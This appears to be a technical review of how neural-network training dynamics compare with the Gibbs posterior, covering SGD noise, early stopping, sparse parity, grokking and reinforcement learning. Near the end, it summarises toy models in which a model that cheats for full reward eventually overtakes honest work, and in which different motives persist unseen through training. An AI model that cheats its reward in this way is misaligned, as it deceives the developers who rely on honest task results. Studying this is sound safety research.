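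Noise can also select among solutions during the stable phase, by pushing the weights towards wider parts of the valley. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing runs with stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, all of which ended at 0.0006. Runs with the same sum of learning rates over all steps reached nearly the same loss, so the effect was weak, at least in these short runs.

Zhou and colleagues argue that selection plays a larger role. In their theory, the probability of ending in a basin is proportional to exp(−L/τ) divided by the square root of the product of its curvatures, where L is the loss at the bottom and τ is the noise temperature. High noise therefore favours wide basins, and low noise favours deep ones. As the theory predicts for lower noise, their runs with the largest batches had reached lower losses and narrower basins after 20,480 steps than those with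 the smallest. But those runs had also trained on 16 times as much text. The formula describes the stationary distribution, so it assumes that a run has had time to cross between basins.

Another of their results fits the river picture better. They quadrupled the batch size at different points in otherwise similar runs, and the loss curves eventually merged no matter when they made the change. Zhou and colleagues say their theory can't fully explain this. If the runs had settled in basins of different depths, their losses should have stayed different. In the river picture, progress downstream at a constant learning rate depends on the number of steps, while jitter depends only on the current batch size, so the curves should merge.

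Reducing the noise can still change a model's behaviour. Wen and colleagues studied a toy language in which a model predicts a person's name from their city. The curvature for a city is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names, so it is zero if everyone there has the same name and 0.75 if four names are equally common. The model therefore learns near-certain facts during the stable phase, while the decay mainly improves predictions where several answers are plausible.

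The schedule also affects which examples the model fits best. Dremov and colleagues found that before the learning rate decayed, their model did best on the text it had seen most recently. After the decay, the last batches had little influence, because the learning rate was almost zero when the model trained on them. The Gibbs posterior, by contrast, doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

### Stopping early

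Stopping a run early also resembles training at a finite temperature, even if the run has no noise. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) works this out for linear regression by comparing gradient flow with ridge regression. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The ridge solution is the mean of a Gibbs posterior with a Gaussian prior of variance v and nβ = 1/(λv).

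In a direction with curvature s, gradient flow starting from zero covers a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the distance to the best fit by time t. Ridge regression with penalty λ covers a fraction s/(s + λ). The two fractions are similar if λ = 1/t, so stopping at time t corresponds to nβ = t/v, and training for twice as long is like doubling the inverse temperature β.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with this matching, the expected squared error in the weights under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. If each method uses its own best setting, the ratio is at most 1.22 on average over a prior with equal variance in every direction. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.004.

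The likeness holds for the posterior's mean but not for its spread. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, the variance left after time t is v·exp(−2ts), whereas the matching posterior has variance v/(1 + ts):

| ts | Distance covered by gradient flow | Distance covered by ridge | Prior variance left by gradient flow | Prior variance left in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 82% | 91% |
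| 1 | 63% | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% | under 0.01% | 9% |

Runs stopped at the same time are therefore more alike than draws from the posterior. For a fixed prior, even the averages of the two match only approximately. Ali and colleagues show that early-stopped gradient flow gives exactly a Bayesian estimate for a different Gaussian prior, but that prior's variance depends on the training inputs and grows with the stopping time.

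Linear regression also has no separate valleys or plateaus. A neural network can have both, so early stopping can determine which policy the developer gets. If training stops while the mouse network still follows policy B, the developer gets the policy that the posterior favours at nβ = 10. This match depends on gradient descent reaching the policies in the same order as the posterior does when it cools.

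## What can the ideal posterior find that limited computation cannot?

A network that stops at policy B might have reached policy C with more steps, but extra steps don't always help. If there are too few data to single out the right answer, even the exact posterior still gives probability to wrong ones. And if the loss is almost flat around the networks that training visits, the gradient gives no useful direction, and the search may take more steps than any developer could run. Learning theorists study this second problem using sparse parity, a task that needs very little data but a lot of computation.

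### Five hidden bits among fifty

Each input is a string of 50 random bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of five of them, so it is −1 when an odd number of the five are −1. The learner has to find which five bits determine the label, and there are 2,118,760 possible sets of five.

A wrong set predicts the right label for exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 21 examples, about one wrong set is left on average, and after 31 the chance that any remain is about one in a thousand. An ideal learner with equal priors on these sets therefore needs little more than 21 examples. With 20 hidden bits among 1,000, there are about 3 × 10^41 sets, but 138 examples are enough to leave about one wrong set on average.

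A neural network's prior also covers many other functions, so the ideal posterior over networks needs more data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) show in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a random network's chance of correlating noticeably with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. But a few ReLU units can compute a five-bit parity, so Buzaglo and colleagues' formula for narrow teachers gives an upper bound on the data the posterior needs. For a network with 100 hidden units and 16 possible values per weight, about 10,000 examples should bring the error rate below 10 per cent.

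This is harder for gradient methods because a set with four of the five right bits still predicts exactly half of the labels correctly, no better than a set with none of them.

### Why averages reveal so little

A gradient is an average over examples, and there are general limits on what any learner can learn from averages. In the statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average over all inputs with an error of up to τ.

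Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations between any quantity between −1 and 1 and all the parities add up to at most 1. With τ = 0.1, at most 100 of the 2,118,760 sets can shift the answer by more than the error, so a typical query rules out at most 100 sets and the learner needs about 21,000 queries. With τ = 0.001, one query can rule out up to a million sets, but estimating an average that precisely takes about a million examples. Either way, the learner must process about two million examples in total. For k hidden bits among n, the work grows roughly as n^k.

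### Elimination and emulation

The argument doesn't apply to learners that use individual examples. With bits written as 0 or 1, such a learner can assign each of the 50 bits an unknown that equals 1 if the bit is one of the five and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns, modulo 2. A few more than 50 examples usually determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time, finds it in about 50³ = 125,000 operations.

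Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because adding equations spreads the errors. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe learning sparse parities from even slightly noisy labels takes about n^k steps, and that several cryptographic schemes depend on this being true. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), exponentially small noise in the gradients is enough to make gradient descent fail from random starting weights, while the same amount of noise in the labels would not affect elimination.

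SGD with one example per step can, in principle, escape these limits. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that it can learn anything that some other algorithm learns in polynomial time, including parities. The starting weights have to encode that algorithm, so that training carries it out, but they don't depend on which function the network is learning.

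Large batches remove this ability. For noisy gradient descent with batches of m examples, Abbe and Sandon prove that

error rate ≥ 1/2 − c · (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

The cross-predictability, CP, is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class. For the five-bit parities, it is 1/2,118,760. The factor c depends on the noise and the length of training. When m is very large and c is moderate, the error rate stays close to one half, but at m = 1 the bound is uninformative.

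Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run another algorithm this way. But their result means that any proof that SGD cannot learn an efficiently learnable target needs a further assumption, such as random starting weights.

### Hidden progress

Ordinary networks do learn small parities. Barak and colleagues tried 15 combinations of architecture and size on inputs of 10 to 30 bits, where the parity depended on 2 to 4 hidden bits. At some learning rate, every combination learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its trials. The error rate usually stayed near 50 per cent for most of the run and then fell suddenly.

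The training times don't fit a random search that eventually succeeds by chance, although this looks like one. A random search would finish on its first attempt more often than on any other single attempt, but none of a million training runs finished unusually early. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different data. Beyond a certain width, adding units didn't shorten training, although it would speed up a random search.

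A smaller case shows what SGD does instead. Suppose the label is the parity of two hidden bits out of five, and a single ReLU unit starts with every weight at 1. The loss is minus the label times the unit's output. Averaged over all inputs, the first step raises the weights of the two hidden bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. The unit can't compute the parity alone, but the hidden bits now have the largest weights.

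This difference shrinks quickly as the problem grows. With four hidden bits among 51, the slopes are about 0.0011 for the hidden bits and 0.0001 for the rest. Barak and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to detect the difference grows as n^(k−1) for k hidden bits among n. For five hidden bits among 50, this is 50⁴, or 6.25 million examples, ignoring constants. An odd number of hidden bits also requires adjusting the unit's threshold.

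A different design can change whether gradient precision or the number of units is the scarce resource. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that a single suitable unit can identify a sparse parity from one gradient if that gradient is precise enough. A much coarser gradient also works if the network has about n^(k−1) specially chosen units, which is more than a million in this example.

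The theory doesn't fully explain the experiments. Barak and colleagues' proof for standard ReLU networks requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and batches of about n^k examples, but their networks also learned with other starting weights and one example per step. For larger n, training times also grew faster than expected from the small cases. Still, the results are strong evidence that SGD did not find the answer by random search, like a Langevin sampler.

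### Targets that gradient descent learns in steps

Simpler terms in a target can lead SGD to the complicated ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of the same four inputs, hidden among d:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

In principle, both functions take a similar amount of data to identify. In the first function, the term z₁ gives the network a gradient towards using z₁ from the start. Once the network uses z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives it a gradient towards using z₂, and so on. For the second function, the network must find all four inputs at once.

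Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the first function and 4 for the second. They conjecture that SGD needs about d^(leap−1) steps or about d steps, whichever is larger, where d is the number of inputs. With 50 inputs, this gives about 50 steps for the first function and 125,000 for the second. They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and some restrictions on how SGD runs.

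In one experiment, a network with 100 inputs was trained on a sum of four products, the longest of which had 14 factors. The shorter products each contained some of the longest one's inputs, so no product added more than five new ones. The network learned the products one after another, with a plateau before each. On its own, the 14-factor product would take about 10^26 steps to learn by the same formula.

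The Gibbs posterior does not depend on the path training takes to a solution. Adding simpler examples or intermediate rewards may therefore make a solution much easier to reach without making it much more probable under the posterior.

Many of these limits apply only to particular ways of training. Abbe and colleagues assume that SGD sees each example once. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reusing examples, changing the loss or slightly altering the target made learning much faster. Most targets that stay hard depend on exact cancellations and become easy after a small change, with parity the main exception.

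Learning can also be hard when there are no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These networks can compute parities. Any local minimum that uses the smallest weights that give its output is also a global minimum. Even without that condition, any imperfect network is connected to a better one by a path along which the loss never rises.

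However, the path can be extremely flat. For the parity of all n inputs, Furman and colleagues found a point from which the loss falls no faster than the distance moved to the power n/2 + 1. With 64 inputs, moving 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10^−33. They don't show that training passes through this point. If it does, the problem there is the lack of a slope, not a barrier that noise could carry the weights over.

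### Hard phases

In other problems, the data determine the answer, but no known fast algorithm can find it. Theorists call this a statistical-computational gap, and physicists call the range of conditions where it occurs a hard phase. *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) lists examples from constraint puzzles, models of magnetism, random graphs and simple neural networks.

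Defilippis and colleagues calculate the gap for a learner that has to recover w, a direction in d dimensions, from noisy values of a function σ(w·x). If λ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, about d/λ examples are enough in principle. The best algorithms in a broad class need about d/λ^β*, where the exponent β* depends on the shape of σ. It is 1 for σ(z) = z², so the two amounts grow at the same rate, but 2 for σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. In the second case, with d = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the ideal learner needs about 100,000 examples and the best algorithms in the class need about 10 million.

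The gap also appears without noise when the target is a wide network. The ideal posterior needs about pd examples to tell the target's p hidden units apart. If the units compute an even function with β* = 2, the fast algorithm needs about p²d. The contributions of units the algorithm hasn't yet learned act like noise.

A gradient method can sometimes do as well as any method that relies on averages. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) modifies gradient descent to reach the statistical-query limit for a related problem in which most entries of w are zero. The change removes a weakness of ordinary gradient descent, but the gap between the statistical-query limit and the ideal learner remains.

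### Sampling can be harder than finding a solution

Finding one solution can be easier than drawing a typical one. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes puzzles with many random constraints on yes-or-no variables. As constraints are added, algorithms that try to sample uniformly from the solutions fail before algorithms that only need to find one. Gradient descent might similarly find a good network when drawing one from the posterior is infeasible, and that network could be quite unlike a typical draw.

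Exact posterior sampling can be intractable even when the prior is easy to sample. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) uses a one-way function f from cryptography, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Drawing a random string s and computing f(s) is easy, but sampling s given f(s) means inverting f. That result concerns generative models, but sampling network weights presents similar difficulties. Abbe and Sandon note that minimising a neural network's training loss exactly is NP-hard, and a posterior sampler at a low enough temperature would solve that problem.

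Noisy parity leads to the same conclusion. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, information theory suggests that the five-bit problem needs roughly 40 examples. With somewhat more, a posterior with a suitable β would concentrate on the right set of bits. A sampler that stayed fast as n and k grew would efficiently solve noisy parity, which cryptographers assume is hard. If they are right, no efficient training method can match the ideal posterior on every task.

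These are worst-case results, and real networks learn many tasks well. Furman and colleagues conclude that practical tasks must have structure that worst-case targets lack. That structure could plausibly be intermediate steps like those in Abbe and colleagues' first function. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as writing programs contain subtasks that resemble parity.

### Grokking as a late arrival

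Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, also happens with parities. Barak and colleagues saw it when they trained networks with weight decay on repeated passes over far fewer than n^k examples. Researchers more often study it with modular addition, where a network sees part of the table of sums a + b modulo a prime p and must predict the rest.

On one reading, the posterior favours the generalising solution from the start, but training takes a long time to reach it. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites measurements by Zhang and colleagues in which generalising solutions occupied a much larger volume than memorising ones. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, still stayed in the small memorising region for a long time.

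The delay could come from slow diffusion among the perfect fits. *How to explain grokking* (2024) estimates that the number of steps needed to generalise would then be about the square of the number needed to memorise. If memorising takes 1,000 steps, generalising would take about a million. This agrees with simulations, but only in order of magnitude, which is weak support. The calculation also assumes that memorising and generalising involve moving similar distances.

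Some causal evidence also suggests that the size of a region matters. Studies reviewed in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) found that keeping networks away from relatively flat solutions delayed generalisation, including in some cases where there would otherwise have been no delay.

Cullen and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient λ over 100 runs of modular addition with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. The estimate, which uses only training data, rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved. We would expect this if the network moved to a solution with higher posterior probability.

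The measured fall in λ is better evidence than their formulas for it. For this network, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for a generic generalising solution, the opposite of the expected order. The values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the hidden layer fixed and counts only the output weights. A trained network may also use fewer effective units than the generic formula assumes, which would lower its λ.

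Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, show most directly that the delay before generalisation is time spent searching. For modular addition and similar tasks, they used each task's symmetry to calculate, before training, a subspace where the generalising solution should lie. A network restricted to this subspace generalised in 150 steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted all its training data. When they removed the subspace, accuracy levelled off at a maximum they had predicted. In ordinary training, the network moved towards the subspace during the delay. The experiment shows that a good solution was available long before training found it, but not that the posterior gave it the most probability.

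### Other explanations for the delay

Researchers disagree about what delays generalisation in grokking. As Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) explain in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Rubin and colleagues had proposed that a shortage of intermediate solutions creates a barrier between memorising and generalising. Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow settling of glass. Luo and Gagné (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, picture the memorising solutions as a spherical shell around a core of generalising ones, and derive the delay from the time training takes to move from the shell to the core.

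Ersoy and Wiesner attribute grokking to a barrier in the loss that the network eventually crosses because of SGD's noise. They tested this with small linear networks. Training found the best solution in about 10 passes through the data from random starting weights, but took about 5,500 from a poorer local minimum. The escape times depended on the learning rate as the theory of barrier crossing predicts. Because they deliberately started the networks in that minimum, the experiment shows that trapping can cause a delay but doesn't show that ordinary training gets trapped.

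Without noise, training might not reach the low-temperature limit of the posterior even in unlimited time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that removing the noise and then training for ever can lead to a different state from training for ever with noise and then reducing the noise to zero. Only the second procedure is certain to give the low-temperature limit.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a model that groks without noise or a barrier. In this model, one weak input feature determines the label exactly, and hundreds of random features match some training labels by chance. Gradient flow quickly uses the random features to classify the training examples correctly. It learns the weak feature much more slowly because the slope for that feature is proportional to the feature's strength, ε, so a feature one-tenth as strong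 takes about ten times as long to learn.

Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in this model, and too much prevents it. With 400 examples, 360 random features and ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 makes the weights that minimise the penalised loss ignore the useful feature completely. Weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior, so these are also the most probable weights, and longer training can't help. With less weight decay, the network reaches a better solution late in training by steadily lowering the loss, and the volume of competing perfect fits doesn't affect this.

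Ersoy and Wiesner suspect that "grokking" covers several mechanisms that produce similar curves. Changing the batch size could help distinguish two of them. If noise has to carry the network over a barrier, doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate should roughly square the number of steps before the network generalises. If the network is slowly learning a weak feature, the number should hardly change.

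## Does the picture hold for reinforcement learning?

In supervised learning, the training examples don't depend on what the network does, so the Gibbs formula can compare every setting of the weights on the same data. But in reinforcement learning, the network produces its own data by acting, and one policy's episodes give only indirect evidence about another policy. A version of the Gibbs posterior exists for this case, and in a small experiment networks moved from simple to complex policies, as this posterior predicts. However, common training algorithms reinforce a behaviour in proportion to how often the network already tries it. Rare behaviours can therefore take far longer to become common than a Gibbs formula implies, and behaviours the network never tries may not become common at all.

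### A posterior built on regret

Elliott and colleagues give each episode a cost, which is the best expected return from its starting position minus the return it actually earned. A policy's regret is the average cost of the episodes it produces. If G_n(w) is an estimate of this regret from n recorded episodes, the posterior is

p(w | data) = φ(w) · exp(−nβG_n(w)) / Z

The exponential comes from a long-standing analogy in control theory, in which probability is proportional to exp(−cost). Bayes' rule alone would not give this form, because rewards do not define a likelihood for every policy.

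The recorded episodes usually come from many policies, such as earlier versions of the network. To estimate the regret of a new policy w, the formula reweights each episode:

G_n(w) = average over episodes of [q_w(episode) / q_old(episode)] · cost

Here q_w is the probability that w would produce the episode, and q_old is the same probability for the policy that did produce it. The ratio q_w/q_old is called an importance weight. Suppose the mouse was following policy A, which goes up or left with equal probability, and reached the cheese in three steps. A makes those three choices with probability 1/8. A policy that always makes them would produce the episode eight times as often, so the episode gets a weight of 8. Randomness in the environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels out.

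The estimate is right on average, provided the old policies had some chance of doing everything the new one would do. With few episodes, it can be badly wrong. If a policy would never have produced any of the recorded episodes, they all get a weight of zero, so its estimated regret is zero and it looks optimal. This ideal can therefore be far too optimistic about untried behaviour, whereas real training tends to neglect such behaviour.

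Elliott and colleagues prove that Watanabe's free energy formula, with its trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, still holds when regret replaces loss. Their main assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the policy class contains an optimal policy, but it can fail when rewards depend on chance. If the mouse can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a 40 per cent chance of 1, the best expected return is 0.5, but an episode in which the gamble succeeds earns 1 and so has a regret of −0.5.

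A policy that is only locally optimal must meet a second condition, which limits how much the regret estimates vary near it. The main assumption guarantees this condition only for the best policies. The theory is interesting because of the policies at intermediate stages of training, but these are at most locally optimal, so the condition has to be checked separately for them. A version of the formula that uses exact regret instead of an estimate does not need the condition.

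### The mouse on the grid

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, with walls around the edge. The mouse and the cheese can occupy 14,520 different pairs of positions, few enough that they could calculate every policy's regret exactly. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The discount factor γ in this setting was 0.98.

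Regret stayed nearly constant for long periods and then fell suddenly. The estimated local learning coefficient λ rose sharply at each fall. Across 25 runs from different random seeds, the averages were:

| Stage | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| To the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

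Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it produced both transitions most often. The results therefore show how λ changes when the stages occur, but not how common the stages are. During the last stage, λ drifted down in every run although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this decline as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy, which the posterior would favour.

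They also trained 14 or 15 networks in each of 12 settings. In the settings with γ = 0.99 and the cheese placed at random in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes, the networks skipped the middle stage. A posterior can also skip a stage. When γ is closer to 1, a slow route reduces the return less, so heading efficiently for the corner has less advantage over moving up and left at random. If we raise B's loss from 0.2 to 0.4 in the earlier example of policies A, B and C, B is never the most probable policy, and the posterior switches directly from A to C at nβ of about 9.

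The comparison with the posterior is more natural in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because each training step collects new episodes and n actually grows with time. Elliott and colleagues also show that gradient descent on G_n gives a form of REINFORCE, so the posterior and SGD share an objective. However, SGD takes a small step from its current weights, while the posterior compares all possible weights using all the episodes collected so far. Elliott and colleagues leave open how the posterior relates to the distribution of networks that SGD produces.

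### A Gibbs distribution over answers

A different Gibbs distribution appears when developers fine-tune language models. They often reward good answers but charge a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If π₀ is the pretrained model's distribution over answers, r(x) is the reward for answer x and c is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

average reward − c · KL(π‖π₀)

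This is the trade-off between loss and distance from the prior again, with the sign reversed, so the best distribution is

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/c) / Z

Korbak and colleagues interpreted this as Bayesian inference in 2022, with the pretrained model as the prior and c as the temperature. Suppose the pretrained model gives a good answer to a prompt 10 per cent of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the reward for the good answer is higher by 1. The best policy then gives the good answer 45 per cent of the time with c = 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with c = 0.1.

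Every run that reaches this optimum ends with the same policy, and that policy's answers are random. Under a Gibbs posterior over networks, with the same numbers and c = 0.5, 45 per cent of runs could instead produce a network that always gives the good answer, and the rest could produce one that never does.

The penalty does not guarantee variety. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that the optimum puts almost all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty. In the example, the good answer reaches 99 per cent probability when its lead is 6.8 times c.

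Tasks with several steps bring a further complication, which Karwowski and Douglas (2025) illustrate with a mountain race in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, then between two paths. On the ridge, one path always leads to a win and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, either path leads to a win with probability 3/4. A runner who makes every choice at random wins half the time from the ridge and three quarters of the time from the forest. Conditioning this random policy on winning therefore gives a new policy that takes the ridge in only 40 per cent of races. But the new policy never chooses the chasm, so it would always win from the ridge and should take the ridge every time. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence.

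Retraining the policy on its own successful runs reduces the mismatch. Each round multiplies the probability of every route by its chance of winning, so after k rounds a route has probability proportional to

prior · (chance of winning)^k = prior · exp(k · log(chance of winning))

The ridge's share rises from 40 per cent after one round to 47 after two, 54 after three and 90 after ten. The number of rounds acts as an inverse temperature. Karwowski and Douglas prove that, when actions have deterministic effects, retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature. If outcomes also depend on chance, conditioning on success selects for luck as well as good choices, and the equivalence no longer holds.

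### Training time as an inverse temperature

The same result holds for continuous training if each behaviour grows in proportion to its reward advantage. Let pᵢ be the share of behaviour i, rᵢ its reward, and r̄ the current average reward. Suppose

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe natural selection. Dividing by pᵢ gives the growth rate of log pᵢ. When two behaviours are compared, r̄ cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio of their shares changes at the constant rate rᵢ − rⱼ. After time t,

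pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0) · exp(t·rᵢ) / Z

This is an exact Gibbs distribution over behaviours, with training time as the inverse temperature. The natural policy gradient method follows this equation in simple cases because it corrects for how strongly each adjustment to the policy changes the probabilities.

Plain policy gradient doesn't make this correction. In the simplest case, each behaviour has an adjustable score θᵢ, and a softmax turns scores into shares, so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(θᵢ). Following the slope of the average reward gives

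dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The extra factor pᵢ appears because a behaviour affects average reward in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose there are two behaviours, and the better one occurs with probability p and earns D more reward than the other. The logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) then grows at the rate D under the replicator equation, but at 2p(1 − p)D under plain policy gradient, which is about a fiftieth of D when p = 0.01.

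Let o be the starting odds against the better behaviour, such as 99 to 1. The two behaviours become equally common after a time of log(o)/D in the first case and [log(o) + (o − 1/o)/2]/D in the second:

| Starting share of the better behaviour | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2/D | 6.6/D |
| 1% | 4.6/D | 54/D |
| 0.1% | 6.9/D | 506/D |
| One in a million | 13.8/D | about 500,000/D |

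The absolute times depend on the learning rate, so comparing times within a column is more informative than comparing them across columns. Making a rare behaviour ten times rarer adds a fixed 2.3/D to the Gibbs time but multiplies the policy-gradient time by about ten. A small prior therefore delays learning much more under policy gradient than under the ideal posterior.

Plain policy gradient also produces long plateaus. The share takes a time of 54/D to rise from 1 to 50 per cent. Nearly half of that time passes before it reaches 2 per cent, while the climb from 10 to 50 per cent takes only 6.6/D. The plateaus in the gridworld are therefore weak evidence for the posterior on their own, and the rises in λ are more specific to the theory.

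### When several behaviours earn the same reward

Plain policy gradient changes the ratio between equally rewarded behaviours, which a Gibbs distribution never does. The research group Geodesic analysed this in a toy model with three behaviours. If two behaviours share the highest reward and the third does worse, the more common of the two always becomes more common relative to the other, because it receives a larger update even though their advantages are equal.

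Suppose a network fails 90 per cent of the time, succeeds in one way 8 per cent of the time, and in another way 2 per cent. A Gibbs distribution keeps the ratio between the two successful behaviours at 4 to 1. Under exact policy gradient, the ratio rises to about 27 to 1 when failures have fallen to 10 per cent, and 88 to 1 when they have fallen to 1 per cent.

Geodesic applied the same model to the motives behind a behaviour. In this version, one pattern of thinking usually fails the task, while two others succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two successful patterns look identical during training, because only success affects the reward. They behave differently in new situations because, in each run, the successful pattern that started with the larger share has come to dominate.

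With unequal rewards, the starting shares can determine what the network learns first. Geodesic considered a model that can honestly complete 80 per cent of its tasks but could get full reward every time by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the network first learns to do the tasks honestly and learns to cheat only much later. If cheating has a share of 0.1 per cent once honest work has taken over, then with the reward gap of 0.2, plain policy gradient takes about 2,500 units of time to make the two equally common, while the replicator equation takes 35. With exact gradients, cheating eventually takes over under either rule, so whether the developer gets an honest model depends on when training stops.

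Both calculations give every behaviour its own score, and a different way of turning scores into shares could change the result. Geodesic also warns that its toy models do not prove that language models will behave the same way.

### Behaviours that training never samples

The equations above use exact averages over everything the policy might do, but a real algorithm has to estimate them from the actions it samples. GRPO, a widely used method for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt, then reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those that score below it. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the group provides no signal.

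If a good answer has a probability of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 samples will not contain it. If its probability is one in a million, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 samples will all miss it. Under the replicator equation, its share would still grow smoothly from the start. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates.

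Random sampling can also lead identical networks to learn different policies. Geodesic simulated runs in which two equally rewarded behaviours began with equal shares. Exact gradients would have kept the shares equal, but when one behaviour happened to be sampled more often in the first few steps, training made it more common and so more likely to be sampled again. The final policies varied more between runs when the batches were small and the learning rate was high.

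In a less controlled experiment, described in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a two-billion-weight language model 60 times, 30 times with each of two ways of asking it to grade its own answers. Within each set of 30, the runs began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, some professed love for the universe, and one praised its own answer as a perfect draft. Because each model graded its own answers, the reward function could change as the model changed. The experiment therefore shows that small differences can grow, but does not isolate the effect of sampling under a fixed reward.

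A network can get better at behaviours it never tried if they depend on the same weights as behaviours it did try. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this using a symbol-rewriting task in which they knew the pretraining distribution and could check every step. They rewarded a transformer only for correct final answers, and it then solved problems held out from training. The claim that training never reinforces an untried behaviour is therefore strictly true only when each behaviour has its own score.

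### How reinforcement spreads between answers

Huang and colleagues measure how much reinforcing one answer affects another. Let Uᵢ be the slope of the log probability of answer i with respect to the weights. A small step that reinforces answer j with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η changes the log probability of answer i by about

η · Aⱼ · (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

The product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is the coupling between the two answers. If it is positive, rewarding one also makes the other more likely. Huang and colleagues calculated it for correct solutions that a language model with seven billion weights gave to mathematics problems. The coupling was much stronger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. Huang and colleagues therefore treat answers that respond alike to training as a single strategy.

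They prove that GRPO and two of its variants are likely to put nearly all the probability on one strategy if the learning rate and answer length are within certain ranges and accuracy stays above zero. In their experiments, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose and then collapsed in two families of language models under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They attribute the collapse to the loss of strategies that other problems required.

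A training method that prompts for several solution methods and balances their progress avoided the collapse and improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points. This supports the explanation, although the method also gives the model hints about how to solve each problem, which may help for other reasons. A Gibbs posterior would also concentrate as its temperature dropped, but its average training reward could not fall. Accuracy collapsed on test problems, so the collapse does not directly contradict that guarantee.

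Coupling also makes it possible to work out when a trait will spread. Let F be the share of answers that have some trait, such as mentioning the grader. Under exact policy gradient,

dF/dt = average over pairs (i, j) of traitᵢ · Aⱼ · (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

where traitᵢ is 1 if answer i has the trait and 0 otherwise, and the policy draws i and j independently. Under the replicator equation, this reduces to F(1 − F) times the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. In that case, a trait spreads only if the answers that have it earn more. In a real network, a trait that makes no difference to reward can also spread if answers with the trait are coupled to answers that earn a high reward.

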